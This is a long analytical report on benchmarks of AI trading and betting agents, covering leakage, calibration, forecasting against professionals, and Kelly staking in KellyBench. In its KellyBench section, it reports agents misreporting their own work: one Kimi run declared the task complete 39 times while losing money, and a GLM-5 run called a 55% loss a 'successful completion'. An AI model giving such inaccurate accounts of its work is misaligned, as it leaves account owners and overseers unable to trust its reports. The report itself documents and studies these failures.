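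The arenas do put agents at a disadvantage. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to perform better inside a hedge fund, with proprietary research and better execution. Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, argues that a model needs an elaborate harness and data platform to have any chance. Sina reports that Alpha Arena's second full season had not begun as of late November 2026, so its results can't yet show whether newer models trade better. Outside the contests, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found no directional edge in two large groups of agents that users had set up.

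### Taking a return apart with rta-bench-1

In November 2026, Wang released rta-bench-1, a backtest meant to separate skill from exposure, luck and leakage. It covers three periods of the US stock market: a rally in 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent starts with $100,000 and may hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies. It makes decisions after the close of every fifth trading day, and its orders are filled at the next morning's opening price, with realistic costs.

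The agent receives only headlines that appeared before the close. Many backtests match news to prices by date alone, which lets an agent trade at the 16:00 closing price on a headline published at 16:05. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news or a raised outlook and sells short after bad news. On the 2026 data, matching by date gave a profit of 0.32% per trade. Matching by the minute of publication and trading from the next opening price gave a loss of 0.067%. The false profit came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the close.

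Agents trade each period both with real names and "blind", with company aliases, day numbers instead of dates, and rescaled prices. Wang split each run's return into alpha and exposure to four factors: the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. In the blind results, the number in brackets is each agent's average market β.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
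|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (0.59) | +0.4% (0.55) | +25.4% (0.34) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (0.35) | −3.7% (0.29) | +0.9% (0.30) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (0.59) | −5.3% (0.58) | +16.9% (0.50) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (0.70) | −8.4% (0.46) | +13.7% (0.47) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (0.23) | +1.4% (0.01) | +7.4% (0.23) |
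| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (0.19) | −1.6% (0.25) | +10.6% (0.19) |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022 and trailed it in 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 did best in the bear market, with a β of almost zero. The 2020 results make all the models and the trend-following rule look better than they are, because the 56 companies are among today's largest. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have earned 40.1% that year.

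Across 91 runs, exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. However, a year of daily returns was only enough to detect a large alpha. The typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha had to reach about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha across all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1% that barely includes positive values.

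Individual trades provide a larger sample than annual returns. Wang replaced the stock in each of 9,101 purchases and sales with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the agents landed at the 54th percentile of the random results, while agents without skill should land at the 50th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four to five expected by chance at each end. Twenty trading days after a decision, the stocks that agents had bought were ahead of the index fund by 1.01%, and those they had sold were ahead by 0.94%.

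The five models that were active traders all favoured companies with positive news, but the news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with the next week's return relative to the index fund. Two of the models also traded without headlines, which changed their returns by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7).

Their behaviour in the 2020 crash is more relevant to prudence. On average they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. This was costly but not necessarily imprudent, because nobody knew in March that prices had reached their low, and an owner who couldn't afford further losses might have wanted to sell. Judging whether it was prudent would require knowing what losses the owner could afford, which the benchmark doesn't specify.

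Wang concludes that agents relying on public prices and news are unlikely to beat the market by more than their exposures explain. The evidence supports this for the agents tested, which made one model call per decision, without tools or long-term memory. None of the six was a flagship model of late 2026, so the results can't rule out that the strongest models would do better.

### How many runs a fair comparison needs

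If results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between two runs of the same model is

average gap = 2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

so the average gap of 5.2 percentage points that Wang measured implies that σ is about 4.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

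runs. For a difference of 2 points, that is 2 × 4.6² × 7.84 / 4, or about 83 runs per model. A difference of 5 points takes about 13 runs each. Even the 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026 would take about five, and Wang ran the three Claude models only once per period in each mode.

A 2-point difference is worth $20,000 on a $1 million account, but a buyer who sees that difference after one run of each model has learned almost nothing about which model is better.

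The formula also assumes that every model's runs vary equally, whereas 5.2 is an average over calm and volatile markets. More importantly, 83 runs through 2026 would show only which model did better that year, not which will do better next year, because all 83 share the same rally and sell-off. Running more copies of an agent reduces the effect of luck in its own choices, but not of luck in which market period it traded.

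The luck of the period takes years to average out. With a one-year standard error of 7.2 points and independent years, an 80% chance of detecting a true alpha of 5% a year would require about 16 years of results from a single account. An alpha of 2% would require about a century. No model stays in service nearly that long, so evidence about skill has to come mostly from individual decisions.

### Tests that report profitable agents

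*When Agents Trade* reaches a much more favourable conclusion. Its benchmark, Agent Market Arena, ran four harnesses with five models each through August and September 2025, trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies once a day. The paper concludes that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies", but its own results contradict this:

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Agents ahead of buy and hold |
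|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.88% | +40.83% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.89% | +23.70% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.66% | +5.02% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.56% | +39.66% | 5 of 20 |

The agents mostly beat buy and hold on BioMarin, the one asset that fell, but staying out of the market would have beaten it too. On the three assets that rose, the agents beat buy and hold in 7 of 60 cases. The comparison also favours active agents because the return formula leaves out trading costs.

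The paper does report a higher Sharpe ratio for one agent on Tesla, 6.47 against 6.00 for buy and hold. With only two months of daily returns, each ratio is uncertain by about 5 in either direction. Some of that error is shared, since both ratios depend on Tesla's price, but a gap of 0.47 is still thin evidence of skill.

Results from one harness, HedgeFundAgent, cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model. HedgeFundAgent produced identical results with all five models on every asset, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla. The paper credits the harness's hierarchy of sub-agents with reducing the variation between models. But exact agreement over two months suggests that either the models' answers had no effect on the orders or the table contains an error. In both cases, these results can't show how much the choice of model matters.

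The University of Hong Kong makes more modest claims for its test, Agentic Trader. *HKU Business School's Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten models that each received $100,000 in April 2026 to trade currencies, precious metals and a stock index at live prices, with the same tools and leverage settings. After six weeks, Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%. DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6, which also lost money, were among the three models that made more than 1,000 trades each. Grok 4.1 Fast made only about 200.

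The school concludes that the results "do not fully align" with its earlier ranking of models on reasoning, and that the best reasoner isn't necessarily the best trader. Six weeks of results support this cautious claim about what happened, but they don't show that Qwen is the better trader. If ten traders had no skill and luck gave their results a standard deviation of 8 points, the first and last would typically also finish about 25 points apart. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether luck normally varies results by that much in this test.

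Both benchmarks used live prices, which rules out remembered outcomes but doesn't make up for the short periods.

### Remembered prices

If a model profits from buying a company's shares in a backtest of 2021, the profit may come from look-ahead leakage, where the model's training text described how the shares later performed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that a backtest alone can't distinguish leakage from economic reasoning, because both produce the same correct forecast.

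In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading harnesses, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. Each harness traded Nasdaq-100 companies in two periods with similar market returns: the middle of 2021, when the market rose 13.79%, and the second half of 2024, when it rose 13.35%. In the later period, whose prices the model could not have memorized, total returns were 50% to 72% lower and Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

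The researchers also tested what models remembered, using 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023. For example, models had to give Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022 and got full marks only if they were within 1%. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 averaged 85% on questions about prices and 90% on questions about trends. When the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators that the agents received, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

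This is strong evidence that the backtested returns were inflated, but the paper overstates the drop when it calls the later returns a statistical zero. A fall of 50% to 72% leaves 28% to 50% of the original return. Two periods with the same overall market rise can also differ in how easy they are to trade, and developers may have tuned the harnesses to older data, which would cause a drop even if the model remembered no past prices.

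A more direct test is to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes on a model's answers while keeping the period unchanged. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) did this with five small models, tested on the stocks of five very large companies. For the most affected model, the average return in the remembered years fell by 67.1%. In 2025, a year the three larger models had no memory of, their average Sharpe ratios changed by no more than 0.10.

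But remembering prices doesn't always lead to profit. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, compared with 0.25 for windows after its training cutoff. Yet showing the model real company names did not improve its forecasts. Across 43 pairs of runs, real names raised the average return by 1.3 percentage points, but mainly because the agents held more of the market. How much memory inflates a backtest therefore depends on the model and the task, and no standard discount can correct for it.

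Testing only on dates after the training cutoff avoids the problem but shortens the test. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so less than half of the 2026 period in rta-bench-1 falls after that date. The usable test period is shortest when a model is released, which is also when buyers are most likely to be choosing it.

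## Confidence: whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

A trading return depends on an agent's forecasts, the size of its bets, and luck. A stated probability is easier to judge because anyone can compare it directly with what happened.

A well-calibrated agent completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. An agent that completes half its tasks and forecasts 50% before every one is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for choosing among tasks. If an agent instead forecasts 95% before each success and 85% before each failure, it discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident.

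AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Two other scores combine calibration and discrimination. With p for the stated probability, and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

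log loss = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both. Suppose an agent gives itself a 90% chance on each of two tasks, then completes the first and fails the second. Its Brier score is (0.1² + 0.9²) / 2 = 0.41, and its log loss is (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 2 = 1.20. Other forecasts for the same two tasks would have scored as follows:

| Forecast for both tasks | Brier score | Log loss |
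|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 2.31 |

When an agent is wrong, raising its stated confidence from 90% to 99% increases its Brier score by about a fifth but doubles its log loss. At 100% confidence, the log loss of a wrong answer is infinite. Log loss is the better guide for an agent that bets, because overestimating its probability of winning leads it to stake too much.

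### Forecasting events in the world

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. The most careful comparison comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer. It then combined each group's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

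The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

This is the difference in log loss multiplied by 100, and it is negative when the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
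| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a bot team would score −20 if it gave 41% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 50%. The summer gap is tiny by comparison and far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two sides are equal. The 95% interval for spring, for example, ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have had a modest lead.

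The gap did not close steadily. It widened from late 2024 to the middle of 2025, then almost disappeared by spring 2026.

A team of ten bots, each with its own harness, drew level with the professionals. The best individual bot scored −4.51 in spring. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, sends each question to several news and search services and combines the results of multiple runs. Metaculus also enters bots that run different models on one standard prompt, and only one of these made the spring top 20. It used GPT-5.1, which averaged 11.32 points against the other standard bots, while the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 at the same reasoning setting. The intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that the older model forecasts better, but it doesn't suggest that buyers should expect the newest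 model to win either.

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots individually by total points. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, the best human had 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first win by an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Cup is weaker evidence of typical skill than FutureEval, because the winner of a large field has usually been lucky as well as good. Ranking by total points may also favour software, which can answer every question without getting tired.

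The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells human forecasts, cites Metaculus as reporting that its professionals lead "by a large margin". That phrase does not fit the spring gap of 1.25 points. Good Judgment also objects that if an AI anchors its forecasts to market prices, they will simply follow the market. This matters more when money is involved, because an agent that copies a market's prices will be about as well calibrated as the market but can't make a profit by trading there.

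### Forecasting their own success

Models do much worse at predicting whether they will succeed themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

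Barkan and colleagues also ordered the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks, which allows a direct test of whether models with higher scores better know when they are likely to be wrong. Overconfidence fell as scores rose among the Claude models, but showed no trend among the GPT and Llama models.

In the second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. On average, half the tasks came from a set that every model had solved and half from a set that every model had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all, while perfect judgment would earn an average of $4.50 over the nine contracts. Each model was told to treat any failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. Each model went through 512 such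 sequences.

Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above 50%, but some models learned to be more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted nearly every contract at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, whereas GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so larger models did not always do better.

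The models that improved barely got better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Declining contracts at random would not have raised their profits, because half of those contracts would have been winners. Their estimates must therefore already have contained useful information, which they used by setting a stricter cut-off for accepting contracts. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the main fault was in the estimates.

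Leaving out borderline tasks, which some models solve and others don't, made the test easier, but requiring models to answer without hidden reasoning made it harder. In a third experiment, models could reason as they worked on 499 longer software repairs, and they gave a new estimate after every step. The reasoning models did no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

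### Newer models

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured the size of the error on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model followed the work and estimated the chance of success:

| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
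| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop did little to show which tasks were likely to fail. Claude's average forecast was close to its actual success rate at some point between the halfway and three-quarter checkpoints, but its AUROC was 0.52 at both, where 0.5 is chance. The copies that reviewed the finished work also did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

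Asking the reviewers to look for bugs lowered their forecasts of success, which improved calibration. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts equally for good and bad work, so it got no better at telling them apart. A second opinion from another company's model also helped little. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work started on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

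Some evidence suggests that stronger models estimate their own success more accurately. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two small models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

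Part of that advantage comes from GLM-5.2 succeeding more often. Adding the gaps to the success rates on the easier benchmark gives average forecasts of about 86% for GLM-5.2 (actual success rate 73%), 77% for Tmax-9B (55%) and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B (42%). The models' success rates differed far more than their forecasts did. GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 was much better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40, but it would have scored about 0.20 by forecasting its average success rate for every task.

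A model can also be both very capable and very poorly calibrated. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The researchers removed eight problems that already had solutions (the model had found two of these while making the list) and five with faulty or unclear statements, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of them. Over the next three weeks, it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

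The model solved nine of 87 open problems, a success rate of 10.3%, but its average forecast was 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time or the 0.09 by forecasting 10%. The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would solve. The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely linked problems.

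### Knowing when to decline

An agent that manages money can often choose to do nothing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks where the right response was sometimes to act and sometimes to hold back, for instance when a necessary detail was missing or a tool had failed. Across all combinations of model and task type, accuracy at acting correlated at −0.25 with accuracy at abstaining.

Comparing different models on the same type of task is more useful to a buyer. The median correlation in that comparison was only −0.16, but it was stronger when the requested action was ambiguous (−0.62), a critical tool failed (−0.54) or a detail was missing (−0.52). The other five types showed no significant link. Some of the trade-off may reflect how ready a model is to act, since a model that always goes ahead will do well only when acting is right.

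*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that Gemini and Llama models gave more informative ratings of their chances of success after considering factors besides their confidence, such as the effort a task would take. But the better ratings did not lead to better decisions about when to abstain. The close match between estimates and decisions that Barkan and colleagues found may therefore not hold for every model or setting.

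General leaderboards show little about how often a model declines to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that current leaderboards don't distinguish a model with 85% accuracy that declines 5% of questions from one with the same accuracy that declines 40%, although the two behave very differently.

### Why skill at outside questions may not carry over

A forecasting-tournament question comes with a deadline, exact criteria for the answer and a score at the end. Metaculus's standard prompt also includes instructions to write down what will happen if nothing changes, describe how each answer could come about, and take into account that the world usually changes slowly. An agent managing an account gets none of this help unless its harness provides it. It must identify without prompting when a plan depends on a forecast, and it may never receive feedback on how good the forecast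 was.

An agent that manages money chooses its own bets, which makes ordinary forecasting errors more expensive. For example, an agent might face 100 prediction markets where Yes and No shares each cost 50 cents, the winning share pays $1, and the true chance of Yes is always 50%. It estimates that chance as 60% in half the markets and 40% in the other half. Its average forecast is correct, and its expected Brier score is 0.26, barely worse than the best possible 0.25. But if it buys one share in each market, it will choose Yes in the first group and No in the second, expecting to win 60% of its bets and make $10 on the $50 it spends. On average, it will win half its bets and break even before fees.

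A similar selection effect probably widened the gap in the conjecture study, because a model that picks the problems it rates most solvable will pick many whose solvability it overrates. In a market, when a price differs from the agent's estimate, other traders may have information the agent lacks. Forecasting tournaments don't test whether an agent takes this into account, because someone else chooses the questions and entrants don't have to decide whether to bet when they disagree with a price.

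## Turning a forecast into a stake: overbetting and ruin

An agent that disagrees with a market price still has to decide how much to bet. Betting too much can shrink its account even when its forecast is better than the market's, while betting too little gains little from a good forecast. The standard rule for choosing the stake comes from a 1956 paper by John L. Kelly on the value of information to a gambler.

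### The Kelly stake

Suppose an agent stakes a fraction f of its balance on an event with probability p. The net odds are r, meaning that each dollar staked earns r dollars of profit if the bet wins. A win multiplies the balance by 1 + rf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets, w of them won, an opening balance of W has become

W × (1 + rf)ʷ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʷ

Over many bets the share of wins settles near p. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average growth per bet approaches

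g(f) = p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is the expected log growth. It peaks where its slope is zero:

pr / (1 + rf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

The numerator is the bettor's edge, or expected profit on each dollar staked, so the stake is the edge divided by the odds. If the edge is zero or negative, the right stake is zero.

For an even-money bet, r is 1 and the formula reduces to 2p − 1. An agent with a 55% chance of winning should stake 10% of its balance, which gives log growth of about +0.0050 per bet. The table shows how the balance would change with other stakes on the same bet, starting from $10,000.

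| Stake | Log growth per bet | Median balance after 200 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.0038 | $21,181 |
| 7.5% | +0.0047 | $25,567 |
| 10% | +0.0050 | $27,228 |
| 20% | −0.0001 | $9,728 |
| 30% | −0.0162 | $391 |

About 26% of agents who staked the correct 10% on every bet would still have less money after 200 bets than they started with.

### Overbetting with a real edge

Now suppose the agent believes its chance of winning is 65% when it is really 55%. The formula gives a stake of 30%. The agent is right that the odds are in its favour, and each bet has an expected profit of 3% of the balance, but the account typically shrinks by about 0.0162 in log terms per bet. One win and one loss at this stake leave 1.3 × 0.7 = 91% of the money, compared with 99% at a stake of 10%, and the agent doesn't win often enough to recover the loss.

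After 200 bets, agents who stake 30% of their balance each time have an average of about $3.7 million, but only because a few very lucky winners have enormous balances. Half of these agents have $391 or less, and only about 22% have more than they started with.

For small edges there is a handy approximation. An agent that stakes k times the Kelly stake grows at about

k(2 − k) × (maximum growth)

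Betting half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth. Betting double leaves no growth, and betting triple loses money about three times as fast as the Kelly stake would make it. An agent that is unsure of its edge should therefore err towards a smaller stake.

Fractional Kelly builds in that caution by staking only a fixed fraction of the calculated amount. A quarter of the overconfident agent's 30% is 7.5%, which restores growth to about +0.0047 per bet, nearly the maximum. A quarter-Kelly bettor can overestimate a small edge up to about eightfold before its growth turns negative. But if the agent had correctly estimated 55%, quarter Kelly would have cut its stake to 2.5% and its growth by more than half.

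When the odds are fair, staking a fraction of the Kelly amount treats the market's probability as evidence, because it is the same as staking the full amount on a blend of the market's probability and the agent's own. The full Kelly stake is (p − q) / (1 − q), where p is the agent's probability and q is the one implied by the odds. A quarter of that is the full stake for a probability a quarter of the way from q to p. In the example, the blended probability is 53.75%, for which the full Kelly stake is 7.5%.

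Professional gamblers reached the same practice by experience. According to Grady and colleagues, Bill Benter, who ran a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, combined its probabilities with the public's and staked a fraction of the Kelly stake. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that most trading agents that size positions with the Kelly rule also use a fractional version, because the full rule is fragile when estimates are wrong. The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) bets a quarter of the Kelly stake for this reason, and a separate module calculates the amount rather than the language model.

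Smaller stakes also make the ride less rough. If a bettor's probabilities are right and its bets are small and numerous, the chance that its balance ever falls to a fraction x of the opening amount is roughly

x^(2/c − 1)

where c is the fraction of Kelly that it stakes. The chance of at some point losing half the money is 50% at full Kelly, 12.5% at half Kelly and under 1% at quarter Kelly. Many owners would find full Kelly unacceptable even with a perfect forecaster.

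However, no staking fraction creates an edge, and without one a smaller stake only slows the loss. If the true chance in the example were 50%, the agent's log growth would be −0.0472 per bet at a stake of 30% and −0.0028 at 7.5%.

### KellyBench: a season with £220

KellyBench tests whether agents can do all of this for themselves. An agent starts the 2023–24 English Premier League season with £220 and works through 120 matchdays. On each one, it sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' closing odds, and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It must place at least one bet of a penny or more before moving on.

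The agent has four tools for viewing matches, placing bets, checking its balance and advancing the season. Seven more let it search and edit files and run programs on a computer with no internet access. The files contain match results from 1993–94 onwards, bookmakers' odds from 2002–03 and player statistics from 2008. The agent has to build its own forecasting model, which it can update with the results it receives after every matchday. A full run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and a run with GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000.

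The reward for each matchday is the change in log wealth:

reward = ln(balance after / balance before)

Over the season, these rewards add up to the log of the ratio of the final balance to the opening balance. Halving the account subtracts as much reward as doubling it adds, and losing everything gives a total reward of negative infinity. An agent that maximised the expected reward would place Kelly stakes.

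The bookmakers' margin makes it hard to profit. The odds for a match imply probabilities that add up to about 105.3%, so a bettor with no skill loses about 5p of every pound staked. On an event with two equally likely outcomes, a winning £1 bet returns about £1.90 instead of £2, so the bettor needs to win 52.65% of the time to break even.

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models five times at its maximum reasoning setting. The log-loss gap in the table compares each model's probabilities with the market's on the bets the model placed, and a positive gap means the market's forecasts were better. The last column gives each model's average score on the experts' 52-point strategy rubric, as a percentage.

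| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Log-loss gap | Strategy mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | +0.016 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | +0.016 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | +0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | +0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | +0.080 | 12.7% |

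Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost the whole bankroll. An earlier version of the benchmark also included Grok 4.20 and Arcee Trinity, but Grady and colleagues dropped them because neither model could reliably finish a season. Two of Trinity's three runs never placed a bet, and one of Grok's went bankrupt, so excluding these models makes the results in the table look slightly better.

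Mean return also penalizes ruin less than the benchmark's own log-wealth reward, whose average falls to minus infinity if a model is ruined in even one run. On that reward, GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi tie for last, even though GLM-5's and Kimi's mean returns differ by 38 points.

In the most profitable run, GPT-5.4 bet imprudently. It staked a flat 8% of its balance on each bet, built the £220 up to £496, and then lost ten bets in a row in March and April. The run recovered when a bet of £8.64 on Arsenal against Aston Villa, at odds of 10, returned £86.40. If that stake was 8% of the balance, the account had fallen to about £108, or 78% below its peak.

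In a logistic regression, the link between strategy marks and ruin, described in the first section, is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The rubric's points for staking (one for full Kelly, two for fractional Kelly) explain some of the link, and differences between models may explain more. Gemini had both the lowest average mark and the most ruined runs. A model that struggles with the task will tend to write a crude strategy and also lose its money, but the crude strategy does not necessarily cause the loss.

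### How the money was lost

Grady and colleagues counted how many of the 25 runs showed each of the main faults. Most runs showed several.

| Fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| No general method for newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Systematic errors on draws or long shots | 22 |
| Failure to use the betting tools correctly | 13 |
| No Kelly or other principled staking when betting | 9 |
| Declaring the season over while it was still running | 8 |
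| Kelly code written but never called | 7 |
| Forecasting model never retrained | 7 |
| Answers leaking into the backtest or predictions | 7 |

Almost every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many then staked differently. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function that its betting routine never called. After about fifty consecutive broken commands in that run, a malformed call staked £251, or 98% of the balance, on Burnley against Luton. That implies a balance of about £256, more than the run had started with. This staking error, rather than a bad forecast, ruined the account. In another run, Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked its entire balance on its final bet.

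Gemini's runs went wrong in more ordinary ways. One placed 13 bets at once on the second matchday, worth 38% of the bankroll in total. The stakes averaged only about 3%, but the simple Kelly formula applies only when each bet settles before the next is placed. A second run lowered its threshold until it accepted bets with a 10% expected loss under its own model, and went bankrupt. A third wrote Kelly code, ignored it and bet a flat £10 each time. An opening bankroll of £220 covers only 22 such bets, and a flat stake doesn't shrink as the balance falls.

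A bettor who always stakes a fraction of the current balance should never reach exactly zero. In practice, minimum stakes, rounding and simultaneous bets can exhaust a small account. One GLM-5 run that used quarter Kelly went bankrupt on matchday 76.

The first match of the season, Burnley against Manchester City, shows how a staking rule magnifies a forecasting error. Burnley had just been promoted and City were the champions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's statistical model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the bookmaker's odds of 8 implied 12.5%. Full Kelly on that estimate is

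(7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7 = 31.5% of the balance, or about £69

The agent used quarter Kelly and staked £17. It added £6 on a draw and £5 on a low-scoring game, and lost all three bets. The Kelly stake grows with the gap between the forecast and the price, so an agent's largest bets tend to include its largest mistakes.

Many such mistakes involved promoted teams. One Kimi run used Sheffield United's winning record across all eras to estimate a 233% edge on the club, which was bottom of the league. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, before the league data began. On the first matchday, a GLM-5 run identified missing data as the source of its apparent edge on Luton and wrote a rule to skip the club's matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted clubs. Opus runs repeatedly noted that an edge was implausible and placed the bet anyway, reasoning that they should follow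 their model.

That last habit may be partly due to the instruction to follow a rule-based strategy. An agent that took the instruction seriously might hesitate to overrule its model in a single match, but it was still free to change the rule, as the GLM-5 run did for Luton.

Some agents also lost track of the season. One Kimi run declared the task complete 39 times while its balance fell from £220 to £40. GLM-5 described a 55% loss as a "successful completion" in a run that eventually lost 62.1%. In its best run, GLM-5 wrote three accurate critiques of its own forecasts, noting that they used a fixed 25% chance of a draw and exaggerated home advantage, but it corrected neither problem.

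### Did adapting help?

Runs that kept adapting to new results lost 11.1% on average, compared with 49.6% for partly adaptive runs and 70.0% for static ones. Grady and colleagues treat the lack of adaptation as one of the main failures, and the size of the gap appears to support that.

But the runs identified as fully adaptive came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which lost only 7.9% and 11.2% across all their runs. The adaptive group may have done well simply because it contained the stronger models.

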